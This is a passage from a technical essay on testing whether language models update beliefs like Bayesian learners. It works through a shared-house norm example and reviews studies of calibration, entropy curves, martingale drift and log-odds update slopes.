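A model's confidence rating may be worse if the model answers and rates itself in the same reply. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for one pattern of internal activity that goes with accuracy and another that goes with high stated confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two patterns were weakly aligned when the model only rated its chance of answering correctly, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. When the model also solved the problem in the same reply, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. These results describe the internal activity of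 one small model and don't show how much its stated confidence would change.

For the house, the experimenter could ask for the distribution before the model names a favorite norm in some conversations, and after it names one in others. If naming N1 first raises its probability, the difference measures the effect of commitment. The experimenter can let the model work through the likelihoods but ask it not to pick a norm until it has written the distribution. Banning all reasoning would be too strict, because reasoning greatly improved models' Bayesian arithmetic in Filbry and colleagues' experiments.

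### Earlier numbers in the conversation

If the whole experiment runs in one conversation, with a complaint added and a new distribution requested each time, the model's earlier numbers stay in the context and can distort later ones in either direction. Suppose the model stated 75%, 20% and 5% after two complaints, and a third complaint arrives. If it anchors on the earlier numbers, it may raise N1 only to 80%, whereas the reference learner would reach 87%. If it takes them as a prior and then applies all three complaints, it counts the first two twice. N1 then reaches 96%, and the entropy is 0.23 bits instead of the reference learner's 0.64.

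*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) points out that a Bayesian may use a stated probability as evidence only with some model of where it came from. Suppose someone says that a coin lands heads with probability s. An observer who thinks this source is right with probability r, and otherwise knows nothing about the coin, should expect heads with probability rs + (1 − r)/2. But the model's own earlier distribution came from complaints that are still in the context, so it adds no evidence and the reference learner ignores it. If the experimenter deleted the complaints and kept only the distribution, it would be correct to use that distribution as the prior for the next complaint.

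The safest design is therefore to start a new conversation for each number of complaints. To measure anchoring, the experimenter can keep the complaints the same and insert a false earlier reply that gives, for example, 40% for N1 in some conversations and 90% in others. Any difference between the new distributions comes from the inserted number.

### What stated confidence tracks

Early studies compared ways of asking models for their confidence, using questions with known answers. Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 that stated confidence could be better calibrated than token probabilities in models trained on human preferences. In 2024, Xiong and colleagues found that models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and that asking for several guesses reduced the calibration error. Those models are now obsolete, but overconfidence has not disappeared.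 In *Probability Is Not Enough*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer open models on competition mathematics and found an average calibration error of 35 percentage points for stated confidence. Researchers have since moved from comparing prompts to tracing how models produce these numbers and trying to change them.

Zhao and colleagues studied wrong answers that two small models gave with high confidence. They replaced each wrong answer with the right one and, when confidence fell, looked for the parts of the network responsible. Adjusting ten of these parts reduced Qwen2.5-3B's calibration error on one set of questions from 0.492 to 0.111. Some of the overconfidence seems to come from how the network produces the confidence figure, so an experimenter can't assume that "95%" reflects a posterior of 0.95.

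Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to train Gemma 3 4B to state its confidence more accurately. Before training, the model stated near-maximum confidence on 98% of trivia questions. The probability that a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one was 0.554, where random guessing would give 0.5. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each training question and trained the model to state a confidence based on how many were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

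The preregistered version failed. It trained only on questions where the model's most common answer was right, so nearly all the examples had high confidence targets, and the score fell to 0.509. Cacioli then included the other questions, a change not in the original plan, and the score rose to 0.774. A control with the confidence targets shuffled among the questions scored 0.501, which suggests the model had learned more than a format.

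Even the successful version would be of little use for measuring a posterior. The model stated either 5% or 95% on 992 of 1,000 test questions. Its answers were right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% of the time when it stated 95%. It had learned to sort questions into two groups rather than to express degrees of belief. The training targets also depended on an answer key, since ten identical wrong answers produced a target of 5% even though they were perfectly consistent. For norms, the target would have to be each norm's share of the sampled answers or, better, the reference posterior.

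Stating confidence in words has a similar problem. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether 13 models use phrases such as "I think" consistently, even if people use them differently. For each sentence containing such a phrase, they sampled further answers and calculated the share that did not contradict it. They defined the phrase's meaning, for a given model and set of questions, as the average share across all sentences containing it.

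These meanings predicted the consistency of new answers to similar questions with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. On other kinds of questions, the error was 0.12 to 0.29. The phrases also differed little in meaning. Much of the apparent similarity in how models ranked them across tasks came from sentences with no uncertainty phrase. Without those, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. The experimenter therefore can't use trivia questions to find out what "probably" means when a model answers "probably N1". Control prompts about the house, with stated probabilities for the norms, would be a better guide.

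Verbal confidence labels can still be better calibrated than numbers. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026) had two older models rate their confidence in each word of a translation. The calibration errors were 0.12 and 0.09 with six verbal labels, compared with 0.26 and 0.24 with numbers.

### Why calibration is the wrong standard

All these calibration errors compare confidence with correctness. Suppose the true norm is N2, but the first two complaints happen to be about labeled food. A model that answers "N1, 75%" gives exactly the answer the evidence supports, but an ordinary calibration test would count it as wrong. The same test would count "N2, 99%" as correct, even though it would be a lucky guess.

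An experimenter could simulate thousands of houses, draw each house's norm from the reference learner's prior, and check whether the stated probabilities match how often the norms are true. The reference learner would be perfectly calibrated, but so would a model that ignored the complaints and gave each norm a probability of 1/3, because each norm would be true in a third of the houses.

The stated distribution should be compared with the reference posterior for the same complaints. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats the probabilities a model prints as one kind of observation, separate from the reference posterior. Total variation distance works well for the comparison. After two complaints, a model that states 90%, 8% and 2% for the three norms is 0.15 from the reference posterior, and one that states 1/3 for each is 0.42 from it.

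This comparison can reveal an error even if the true answer is never known. In one of Dixon's financial scenarios, two of the five pieces of evidence were literal cues for one market state, and GPT-4.1-mini put almost all of its token probability on that state. The reference posterior, based on the prior and all five pieces, was 94% for a different state.

The reference learner should again start from the model's own prior. If that prior is 20%, 60% and 20%, the learner gives N1 only 54% after two complaints, so a model that states 54% is not underconfident.

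## Does uncertainty shrink at the right rate?

Comparing a model's distribution with the reference posterior after two complaints tests the model at only one stage. To find out how the model learns, the experimenter has to repeat the comparison as complaints accumulate. The simplest way is to track the entropy of both distributions.

### The entropy curve

Six prompts are enough for this test. The first contains no complaints, the next four contain one, two, three and four complaints about labeled food, and the sixth adds the complaint about the unlabeled eggs. Each prompt goes into a new conversation so that earlier answers can't anchor later ones. For each prompt, the experimenter uses one of the three readings to get a distribution over N1, N2 and N3, then computes its entropy and plots that beside the reference learner's entropy.

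Every prompt has to state the reference learner's assumptions: exactly one of the norms holds, all 16 kinds of incident happen equally often, and one complaint in ten concerns an incident picked at random. If a prompt left out the last assumption, a model could reasonably assume that complaints are firm and become more certain after the eggs.

The table also includes two imperfect learners. One gives each complaint half weight by taking the square root of its likelihoods, and the other gives each complaint double weight by squaring them.

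| Complaints | Reference learner (bits) | Each complaint counts half | Each complaint counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 1 labeled food | 1.40 | 1.53 | 1.00 |
| 2 labeled food | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.39 |
| 3 labeled food | 0.64 | 1.21 | 0.13 |
| 4 labeled food | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| 4 labeled food, then 1 unlabeled | 1.12 | 1.36 | 0.96 |

All three learners become less certain after the eggs, so a rise in uncertainty alone does little to show whether a model weighs evidence correctly. The learners' curves are easier to tell apart after two or three complaints, so an experimenter who relies on repeated sampling should take most of the samples there. Ten samples per prompt are too few to distinguish the curves.

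### Controls

If the complaints are independent, their order affects the path to the final posterior but not the final posterior itself, so the experimenter should shuffle them. When the eggs come first, the reference learner's entropy drops at once from 1.58 bits to 1.11, then stays between 1.07 and 1.12 through all four complaints about labeled food, while the probability of N1 climbs from 0.03 to 0.42. A model's curve should therefore be compared with a reference curve for the same order, and only the final distributions have to agree across orders. Averaging over shuffles, as Jayasekera and colleagues do, gives a better estimate of the final posterior but hides how much the order mattered, so the experimenter should also report the spread across orders.

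Repeating a message in the prompt tests whether a model mistakes repeated text for new evidence. If Ana complains about her yogurt on Monday and again on Thursday, the second complaint is new evidence and lowers the entropy from 1.40 bits to 1.00. If someone instead forwards Monday's message to the group again, the entropy should stay at 1.40. The prompt needs dates and senders to make the difference clear.

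Current models vary a great deal in how well they discount dependent evidence. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models six reports from two sources and told them the prior, the reliability of each report and how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other. Three copies of one report should count as one, but Claude Haiku 5.5, with its reasoning turned off, gave them the weight of 2.9 independent reports. Three agreeing reports that were only partly dependent should have counted as 1.70, and both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.002 of that.

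Telling a model to count each source only once is a risky remedy. When the reports from one source were independent, this instruction made Opus 5.5 and Sol worse, because they followed it and discarded good evidence. In the house, it could lead a model to ignore Ana's complaint on Thursday.

Tests should also control for layout. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, found that splitting the same content into more records shifted models' decisions by 10 to 33 percentage points, and merging records shifted them the other way by 9 to 32 points. Four complaints in one message should have the same effect as four complaints in separate messages, as long as the single message makes clear that there were four incidents.

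The experimenter can check whether a model becomes more certain just because the prompt gets longer by replacing the complaints with irrelevant lines, such as "A parcel arrived for Ben on Tuesday." The entropy should stay at 1.58 bits. A complaint about music at midnight would be a poor choice, since it suggests that the house has norms beyond the three listed.

The wording of the complaints should also vary, but not in ways that add evidence. "Who ate my yogurt?" and "Someone has eaten my yogurt" are interchangeable, but "My name was on that yogurt!" suggests that the label is what matters, so a model can reasonably move further toward N1 after reading it.

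### Sharpened answers or too much weight on the evidence?

If a model passes these controls and its entropy follows the last column of the table, it may be counting every complaint twice, or it may be updating correctly but outputting squared probabilities because of post-training. With equal priors, both explanations predict the same probabilities at every step, including after the eggs, so neither the entropy curve nor the full distributions behind it can distinguish them.

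The prompt could set a prior that favors one norm by saying that the newcomer's house was picked at random from five, of which four follow N2 and one follows N1. The prior odds are then 4 to 1 for N2 over N1, and N3 has probability zero. The table gives the probability of N2 as complaints about labeled food come in.

| Complaints | Reference learner | Correct updating, output squared | Each complaint counts double |
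|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Sharpening squares the odds, which exaggerates the effect of both the prior and the complaints, whereas overreaction exaggerates only the effect of the complaints. The sharpened model's odds are therefore already 16 to 1 before anyone complains. After two complaints, its odds are nearly correct, because the correct odds are close to even and squaring even odds doesn't change them. An experimenter who measured only at that point would miss the sharpening.

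Real models may also give the prior too much or too little weight. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) points out that, in research on people, moving too little from a prior doesn't by itself show whether someone overweights the prior or underweights the evidence. The experimenter can separate the two by keeping the complaints fixed and changing the prior odds on N2 from 4:1 to 1:1, and then to 1:4. Each change should divide the model's final odds on N2 by four. It divides them by 16 if the output is squared, and by less than four if the model gives the prior too little weight after seeing complaints. The experimenter can then measure the weight of the evidence by keeping the prior fixed and varying the complaints.

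Shao and colleagues estimated such weights from their data. With reasoning turned off, GPT-6 Luna relied heavily on the prior and gave the evidence a weight of 0.28, where 1 would be correct. This underreaction is the opposite of what the squared curve suggests, so models may not all err in the same direction.

The test works best with one-letter answers, because with longer ones, sharpening each token differs from sharpening the whole answer. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives an example in which a model writes two letters. It starts with "a" 60% of the time and then almost always writes a second "a", but after "b" either letter is equally likely. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers gives those that begin with "b" a total probability of 21%, while halving the temperature at each letter gives them 31%. Like "b", a norm that can be worded in many ways would lose probability for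 reasons unrelated to the prior or the complaints.

Stating numbers also encourages the model to calculate. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) gave models the contents of the urns, the prior and the chips drawn, and nine of ten model configurations combined the evidence correctly to within rounding. A model that does this well may still overreact to evidence when it isn't given the likelihoods, so the experimenter should run a version that states the prior but leaves out the 16 incidents and the noise. That version has no single correct posterior, but each change to the prior should still divide the odds by four, whatever likelihoods the model assumes.

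### Belief that drifts without evidence

Another test relies on the martingale property and needs no agreement about the prior or the likelihoods. Under this property, a Bayesian reasoner cannot expect its belief to drift in a known direction, because if it expected to find N1 more probable tomorrow, it would already have reason to find N1 more probable today.

After two complaints about labeled food, the reference learner gives N1 a probability of 0.75. It also has a view about the next complaint:

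| Next complaint | Probability | N1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled food | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Unlabeled food | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Shampoo, batteries and the like | 0.07 | 0.50 |

After the next complaint, a small rise in the learner's probability for N1 is likely and a large fall is unlikely, and the average is still 0.75. The learner does become more certain on average, with its entropy falling from 1.00 bit to about three quarters of a bit.

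The experimenter can test this by having the model write the next complaint, adding it to the prompt and measuring the distribution again. Over many repetitions, the average probability of N1 should not change, because the model has received no new information from the house. If the average rises, the model is treating complaints it wrote as evidence.

Falck and colleagues ran the first such test on language models in 2024. They gave the models 50 coin flips and had them continue the sequence. When the models added 25 flips, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, and GPT-4 was the main exception. When they added 100, more models fell outside that range. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on numbers drawn from a bell curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short texts about patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

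They also measured how fast uncertainty shrinks. A Bayesian's squared error in estimating a coin's bias is roughly inversely proportional to the number of flips, so four times as many flips halve the typical error. The uncertainty of Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after only a few flips. Mistral 7B and the largest GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

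Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. That is a fair conclusion about the whole system for the models they tested, but their test doesn't show whether the fault lies in updating or in sampling. Suppose a model updates perfectly but always writes the most likely next complaint. It will write about labeled food every time, so N1 will always rise from 0.75 to 0.87. The drift then comes from poor sampling, which post-training tends to make worse, and not from how the model treats evidence. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction training may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on the coin flips. To separate the two faults, the experimenter can draw the next complaint from the model's token probabilities, or present each kind of complaint in turn and weight the results by those probabilities.

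In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for drift in ordinary multiple-choice questions. They told a model to answer the same question repeatedly in one reply and calculated the probability of each option from the logits at every step. Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting five answers from separate conversations into the prompt removed most of the drift. Further training that pushed early predictions toward later ones reduced drift in both models tested.

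A model's belief can become stable without being accurate. On a set of commonsense questions, Llama 3.1 8B was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but only 50% of the time when Kim and colleagues took its belief from the repeated answers without the five extra ones. Its own early answers had pulled it toward a stable but worse distribution. In the house example, a model could pass a martingale test after a few answers and still have learned far too much or too little from the complaints.

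### When real data arrive

Researchers can also test the martingale property with real evidence. *Martingale Score* (2025) regresses the change in belief on the earlier belief. For a Bayesian, the slope is zero. A positive slope means entrenchment, where beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean, and a negative slope means they tend to swing back, as when a learner overreacts to new data. The paper reports entrenchment in models that kept reasoning about a question.

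Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, found the opposite when models received data. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose batches of experiments in tasks such as improving a protein or finding the best conditions for a reaction, and saw the results after each batch. Another language model read their reasoning and estimated how likely they thought each ingredient was to belong to the best combination. These estimates correlated at 0.76 with beliefs inferred from the experiments the models chose.

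The slope was negative at every step. Beliefs also moved more than the drop in uncertainty could justify, which is a separate sign of overreaction. The first results moved beliefs about three times as far as later ones did on average, and Akke and colleagues infer that the first batch overwrote most of what the models had believed.

The factor of three would be weak evidence by itself, because a good learner often updates most at the start, when it has the least evidence. The slope and the excess movement make the case for overreaction much stronger. The overreaction also persisted when the researchers replaced the chemistry with arbitrary labels such as "birch" and "Lamborghini", so it can't just be a reasonable response to unreliable recall of chemistry.

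Their correction for measurement noise matters to anyone who repeats the test. If chance makes the earlier measurement too high, the later one will tend to be lower, so the belief will seem to have fallen. Suppose the true probabilities of N1 vary across sets of complaints with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the experimenter estimates each from ten draws, with a standard error of 0.14. A perfect Bayesian would get a slope of about −0.3. With 200 draws per estimate, the slope would be about −0.02.

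### Learning from a single example

The number game is closer to the house example, because the learner has to work out which set of things a rule covers. A player sees a few numbers, such as 2, 4 and 6, and judges whether other numbers from 1 to 100 follow the same rule. In the usual Bayesian model, the hypotheses are mathematical rules and intervals. The model gives smaller sets more weight, following the size principle, and averages over all the hypotheses that still fit the examples.

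In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) gave OpenAI's o1-mini 255 sets of one to four examples and asked about all 100 numbers, ten times each. After one example, people accepted nearby numbers and numbers that shared a simple property, such as other multiples of 5 after seeing 15. o1-mini accepted almost nothing except the example itself. After four examples, o1-mini was about as close to the Bayesian model as people were.

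Bazigaran and Sohn then removed parts of the Bayesian model to see which version best matched o1-mini. The best match had no prior and no averaging, and picked the hypothesis with the highest likelihood. After seeing a single 10, it picks the set containing only 10. On a scale where 0 means identical answers, its distance from o1-mini was 0.42, compared with 0.56 for the standard model. The standard model was closer to people, at 0.36 compared with 0.66. In the house, a learner like this would pick N1 after one complaint about labeled food, and its entropy would be zero, while the reference learner's would still be 1.40 bits.

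Another explanation, which the variants didn't cover, is that the model averaged over hypotheses and then always gave the more probable verdict. After one complaint, the reference learner gives Ana's unlabeled milk a 0.44 chance of being forbidden. A model with the same belief that always picked the likelier verdict would answer "allowed" ten times out of ten, and would appear not to generalize at all. With more examples, the probabilities move toward zero and one, so always picking the likelier verdict matters less, which would produce the same improvement between one example and four. Token probabilities for "yes" and "no" could have distinguished the two explanations.

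o1-mini dates from 2024 and is long out of date, and researchers have tested newer models mostly on other tasks. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* comes closest to an entropy curve, since it records the stated probability of a scientific hypothesis after every number of pieces of evidence from 0 to 16. All the models became more confident in the correct label as evidence accumulated. But on a measure of how well they weighted the evidence, where 1 is correct, the leading general models all scored below a specially trained model's 0.89. Together with the near-perfect results of Opus 5.5 and Sol on fully specified problems, this suggests that the best current models have mastered the arithmetic of updating, and that what remains difficult is judging how much a piece of evidence is worth when nobody says.

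### Poor priors or poor updating?

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, reach a more favorable conclusion than most of these studies. They measured the probability that small open models gave to "heads", and every model favored heads before seeing any flips. Telling a model how biased the coin was helped little. Models without instruction training still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80% whatever the prompt said, and instruction-trained models did somewhat better, mainly when the stated chance was 0% or 100%. Showing a model actual flips helped much more. As few as three noticeably improved the predictions, although even 100 did not remove the error. Gupta and colleagues attribute the remaining errors mainly to poor priors and think the updating is broadly Bayesian.

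Their own data only partly support this. To describe how predictions changed over 100 flips, they had to assume that each new flip multiplies the weight of all earlier flips by a constant factor. A Bayesian who believes the coin never changes would have a factor of 1. The best fit was 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.47 for its instruction-trained version. For Mistral 7B, the factor rose from 0.69 to 0.91 with instruction training, so this training doesn't always make a model forget faster. Some forgetting was reasonable, because the coin's chance of heads switched from 75% to 25% halfway through. But with a factor of 0.47, all past flips together never count as more than about two flips, which is too few to estimate a coin's bias.

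Forgetting of this kind would have a large effect in the house example. After four complaints about labeled food, a learner that discounts old complaints by 0.47 would have an entropy of 1.09 bits, and more of them would never bring it below about 1.06. After the eggs, its entropy would still be 1.09 bits instead of rising as expected. Its probability for N2 would rise from 0.22 to 0.71, well above the reference learner's 0.56.

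Forgetting helps reconcile the coin-flip study with the failures above. Gupta and colleagues mostly tested whether predictions move toward the observed frequency. A learner that discounts older examples can pass that test even though its uncertainty stops shrinking, much as Falck and colleagues found for some models. Such a learner also gives the latest evidence too much weight, as the models did in the biochemistry tasks. But forgetting can't fully explain the biochemistry results, because later updates were better calibrated than the first, and a constant discount would keep producing overreaction of about the same size.

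Model size also matters. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) repeated the coin test on seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 50%, while those of the larger models often went too far toward 0 or 100%. The smaller models' curves also changed visibly depending on whether the flips arrived one at a time or all in one prompt.

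In another of their tasks, models had to infer which of four types a user belonged to from a series of film ratings, and then predict the user's next rating. This resembles inferring a norm and then giving a verdict. Llama's 70-billion-parameter model was closer than its 3-billion version to the Bayesian probabilities for the user's type (a total variation distance of 0.45, compared with 0.61), but further from those for the next rating (0.53, compared with 0.28). Some distance was unavoidable because the reference learner knew more about the four types than the models did, but that can't explain why the larger model was closer on one question and further away on the other. In the house, the experimenter should therefore draw separate curves for the norms and for the verdicts on the milk and the shampoo, since a model may learn at a reasonable rate on one curve but not the other.

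## Does belief shift to the right norm?

After four complaints about labeled food, the reference learner gives N1 a probability of 0.93 and N2 0.065. A model that swapped these two norms' probabilities at every step would have the same entropy curve, but it would end up giving the wrong norm 0.93. To catch this error, the experimenter has to track which norm gains probability from each complaint, and how much.

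### Log-odds

The odds on N2 over N1 are the probability of N2 divided by the probability of N1. Log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. With logarithms to base 2, zero means that the two norms are equally probable, each step of 1 doubles the odds, and negative values favor N1. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two likelihoods, so on the logarithmic scale it becomes an addition:

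log-odds after the case = log-odds before the case + log₂ [P(case | N2) / P(case | N1)]

The last term is the change the case warrants. The experimenter measures the model's log-odds before and after each of many cases, plots the observed changes against the warranted ones, and fits a line. A Bayesian's line has a slope of 1. If the slope is between 0 and 1, the model updates too little. If it is above 1, the model updates too much, and if it is negative, the model tends to move toward the wrong norm. A slope of 2 could also come from squared outputs. The experimenter can check for this by changing the stated prior, as with the entropy curve.

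In the shared house, each complaint about labeled food warrants a change of 0.96 toward N1. The fifth complaint, about the unlabeled eggs, is 19 times as probable under N2 as under N1, so it warrants a change of 4.25 toward N2. This complaint raises the reference learner's odds of N2 over N1 from 0.07 to 1.32. A learner with the same starting odds but a slope of 0.5 multiplies them only by the square root of 19, to 0.30, and still gives N1 more than three times the probability of N2.

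| Learner | Odds on N2 over N1 before the eggs | After the eggs | Slope for the eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference learner | 0.07 | 1.32 | 1 |
| Gives only the eggs half weight | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| Gives every complaint half weight | 0.26 | 1.15 | 0.5 |
| Keeps 70% of its earlier log-odds | 0.07 | 2.94 | 1.27 |

A learner that gives every complaint half weight still ends up preferring N2, as it should, because it learns too little from the first four complaints as well as the later ones, and the two errors nearly cancel. Checking only which norm the model favors at the end would therefore not show that it learns too little from each complaint.

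The forgetful learner in the last row gives the eggs the right weight but appears to overreact because it has discounted the earlier evidence for N1. If the fifth complaint were about labeled food, this learner would become slightly less sure of N1, with odds of 13 to 1 instead of 14 to 1. The experimenter can separate forgetting from overreaction by estimating two weights, one for the earlier log-odds and one for the new case. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) reports both errors in people. Their log-odds shrank toward even odds, but they overreacted to informative signals.

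A single slope can also hide a difference between how a model responds to evidence for its current view and evidence against it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that advice opposing a model's answer changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as it would have changed an ideal Bayesian's, while supporting advice changed it about 1.1 times as much. In the house example, the experimenter should fit one slope to complaints that favor the leading norm and another to complaints that count against it.

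The slope may also change as cases accumulate. For the reference learner, the tenth complaint about labeled food adds as much to the log-odds as the first. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models a language model's log-odds as growing less than proportionally with the number of examples, to fit observations from earlier studies. If the log-odds grew with the square root of that number, sixteen complaints would shift them only four times as much as one. A slope measured over the first few complaints would then poorly predict how the log-odds change over a long conversation.

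This test requires accurate measurements of small probabilities. If a model matches the reference learner, ten answers sampled after the fourth complaint would contain no N2 about half the time. The estimated odds would then be zero and the log-odds undefined. A stated probability of 0% causes the same problem. Token probabilities work better, and a few hundred sampled answers can also work.

### Why not just compare probabilities?

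The same evidence can change a probability by very different amounts. If the only candidates are N1 and N2, the complaint about the eggs raises the probability of N2 from 6% to 57%. A second complaint about unlabeled food raises it to 96%, and a third to 99.8%. These increases are about 50, 39 and 4 percentage points, although each complaint should raise the log-odds of N2 by the same 4.25.

*Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) examines this problem in forecasting. The researchers gave seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, 40 prediction-market questions whose outcomes the researchers already knew. Each model forecast four times, first without background and then with more and more evidence. The researchers measured the update slope, which is how much probability the model added to the true outcome per step. If that probability never falls,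 the slope cannot exceed 0.4 times the difference between 1 and the first forecast. A model that starts at 0.5 can therefore reach a slope of 0.20, while one that starts at 0.9 can reach only 0.04, however well it updates.

This makes *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) hard to interpret. The paper paired forecasting questions with 1,613 news items and compared changes in models' forecasts with changes in human forecasts. The models had at most eight billion parameters, and their forecasts often moved in the right direction but much too little. Some of that shortfall may be real underreaction to the news. But a model that starts closer to certainty than the human forecasters has less room to move, and human forecasts are an imperfect guide to how much each news item should change a forecast.

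Jenkins and Cardei's other result matters even to an experimenter who uses log-odds. A language model wrote the evidence, and in one version it was given the outcome and instructed not to reveal it. That evidence raised the average probability of the true outcome from 0.52 to 0.69, while evidence written without the outcome raised it only to 0.57. An audit found explicit hints in fewer than 2% of cases. Writers given the outcome may have chosen or strengthened evidence for it, or writers without it may have produced weak evidence. Jenkins and Cardei could not fully separate the two explanations.

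A writer who knows that N1 is true can just as easily slant complaints about shared food, for example by adding indignant mentions of labels. A safer method is to have a program draw each incident from the true norm and pass only the incident to the writer.

### Using the model's own likelihoods

In the house, the experimenter calculates the warranted change from 16 kinds of incident and a known noise probability. Ordinary conversation has no such numbers. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, took the likelihoods from the model itself. One of their topics was a speaker's favorite novelist, and they computed three token probabilities in separate runs:

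- For the prior, the prompt contained a little conversation and "My favourite author is", and they computed the probability of a name such as "Jane Austen".
- For the likelihood, the prompt named the author first and continued with "I prefer reading". They computed the probability of a piece of evidence, such as "social observers".
- For the posterior, the prompt contained the evidence first, and they computed the probability of the author's name again.

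They then compared two authors at a time. For each pair, they calculated the warranted change in log-odds from the ratio of the likelihoods, and the observed change from the prior and posterior. Ten topics with several conversations each gave 6,460 comparisons per model. The models came from five families, had up to about 15 billion parameters, and had no post-training.

Every model updated too little. For the ten tabulated models, the slope was between 0.295 and 0.482, less than half of what Bayes' rule requires. Belief moved in the right direction in 64% to 76% of comparisons. Consistency, measured as the correlation between observed and warranted changes, rose from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model. Across all the models, consistency had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of model size. The slopes mostly rose with size as well.

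Measurement error may explain part of this caution. The probability of a phrase such as "social observers" depends on word choice as well as on the author, and random error in the warranted changes flattens the fitted line. If all the scatter came from this error, and the line is an ordinary least-squares fit, the true slope would be the fitted slope divided by the squared correlation. That would be 0.87 instead of 0.48 for the largest Qwen model, and above 1 for the two smallest. The results therefore suggest that the larger models underreact, but they don't show by how much. Imran and colleagues do not settle on a cause, but note that slopes were lower for less probable evidence. In the house, the likelihoods are known, so this measurement error does not arise.

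A deeper weakness of using the model's own likelihoods is that they test coherence, not accuracy. Suppose a model assigns the complaint about the eggs only twice the probability under N2 that it does under N1, and doubles its odds from 0.07 to 0.14. Its slope is exactly 1 when calculated with its own likelihoods but 0.24 with the reference learner's, and its odds still favor N1 by seven to one. Imran and colleagues use a correlation partly because a model that spread its probability evenly over all text would have no coherence error.

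A model can also be coherent but far too certain. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude, like people, stated posteriors that matched those calculated from their own priors and likelihoods. Yet in one of the paper's replications, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite, meaning that the models treated the evidence as impossible under one of the hypotheses. Updating coherently from such a ratio is easy, since any prior between zero and one leads to certainty. In the house example, a model with such a ratio would rule out N1 as soon as someone complained about unlabeled eggs, leaving no chance that the complaint was a mistake.

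Incoherence is still a useful warning. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether seven frontier models' probabilities were consistent with the average over a hidden variable, the relation that links verdict probabilities to norms. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold across the models, and persistent incoherence on a question was a sign that the answer was wrong.

Filbry and colleagues ran both kinds of test. Their protein task tests accuracy, because the prompt supplies the probabilities. Their game of twenty questions about animals tests coherence, because they calculated the correct posterior from the model's own judgments of how well each animal fitted each answer. Without reasoning, newer models often identified the most probable protein but gave it too much or too little probability. By the end of both tasks, models without reasoning gave the true answer over 30 percentage points less probability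 on average than a Bayesian that also chose its own experiments. Reasoning greatly reduced this gap, and in the simpler protein task, Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian throughout. A language model can therefore reach the right hypothesis, at least when the prompt supplies the hypotheses and all the probabilities.

When a model isn't given the probabilities, a large update isn't necessarily a good one. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* measured how far evidence moved each model's log-odds from its starting belief. The model whose log-odds moved most, Qwen3 with reasoning turned off, also had the worst Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a model's probabilities and the actual outcomes.

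### When no simple rule fits

Comparing N1 with N2 assumes that the right norm is already on the list. A harder test is whether a model moves toward a more complex norm when exceptions to the simple ones form a pattern. Suppose the newcomer asks about several acts of taking labeled food, and four of the verdicts are unexpectedly "allowed". N1 alone explains these verdicts equally badly whether or not the four items have something in common. But if all four were spoiled, N1 probably has an exception for spoiled food. If they have nothing in common, the verdicts are more likely to be errors or isolated exceptions.

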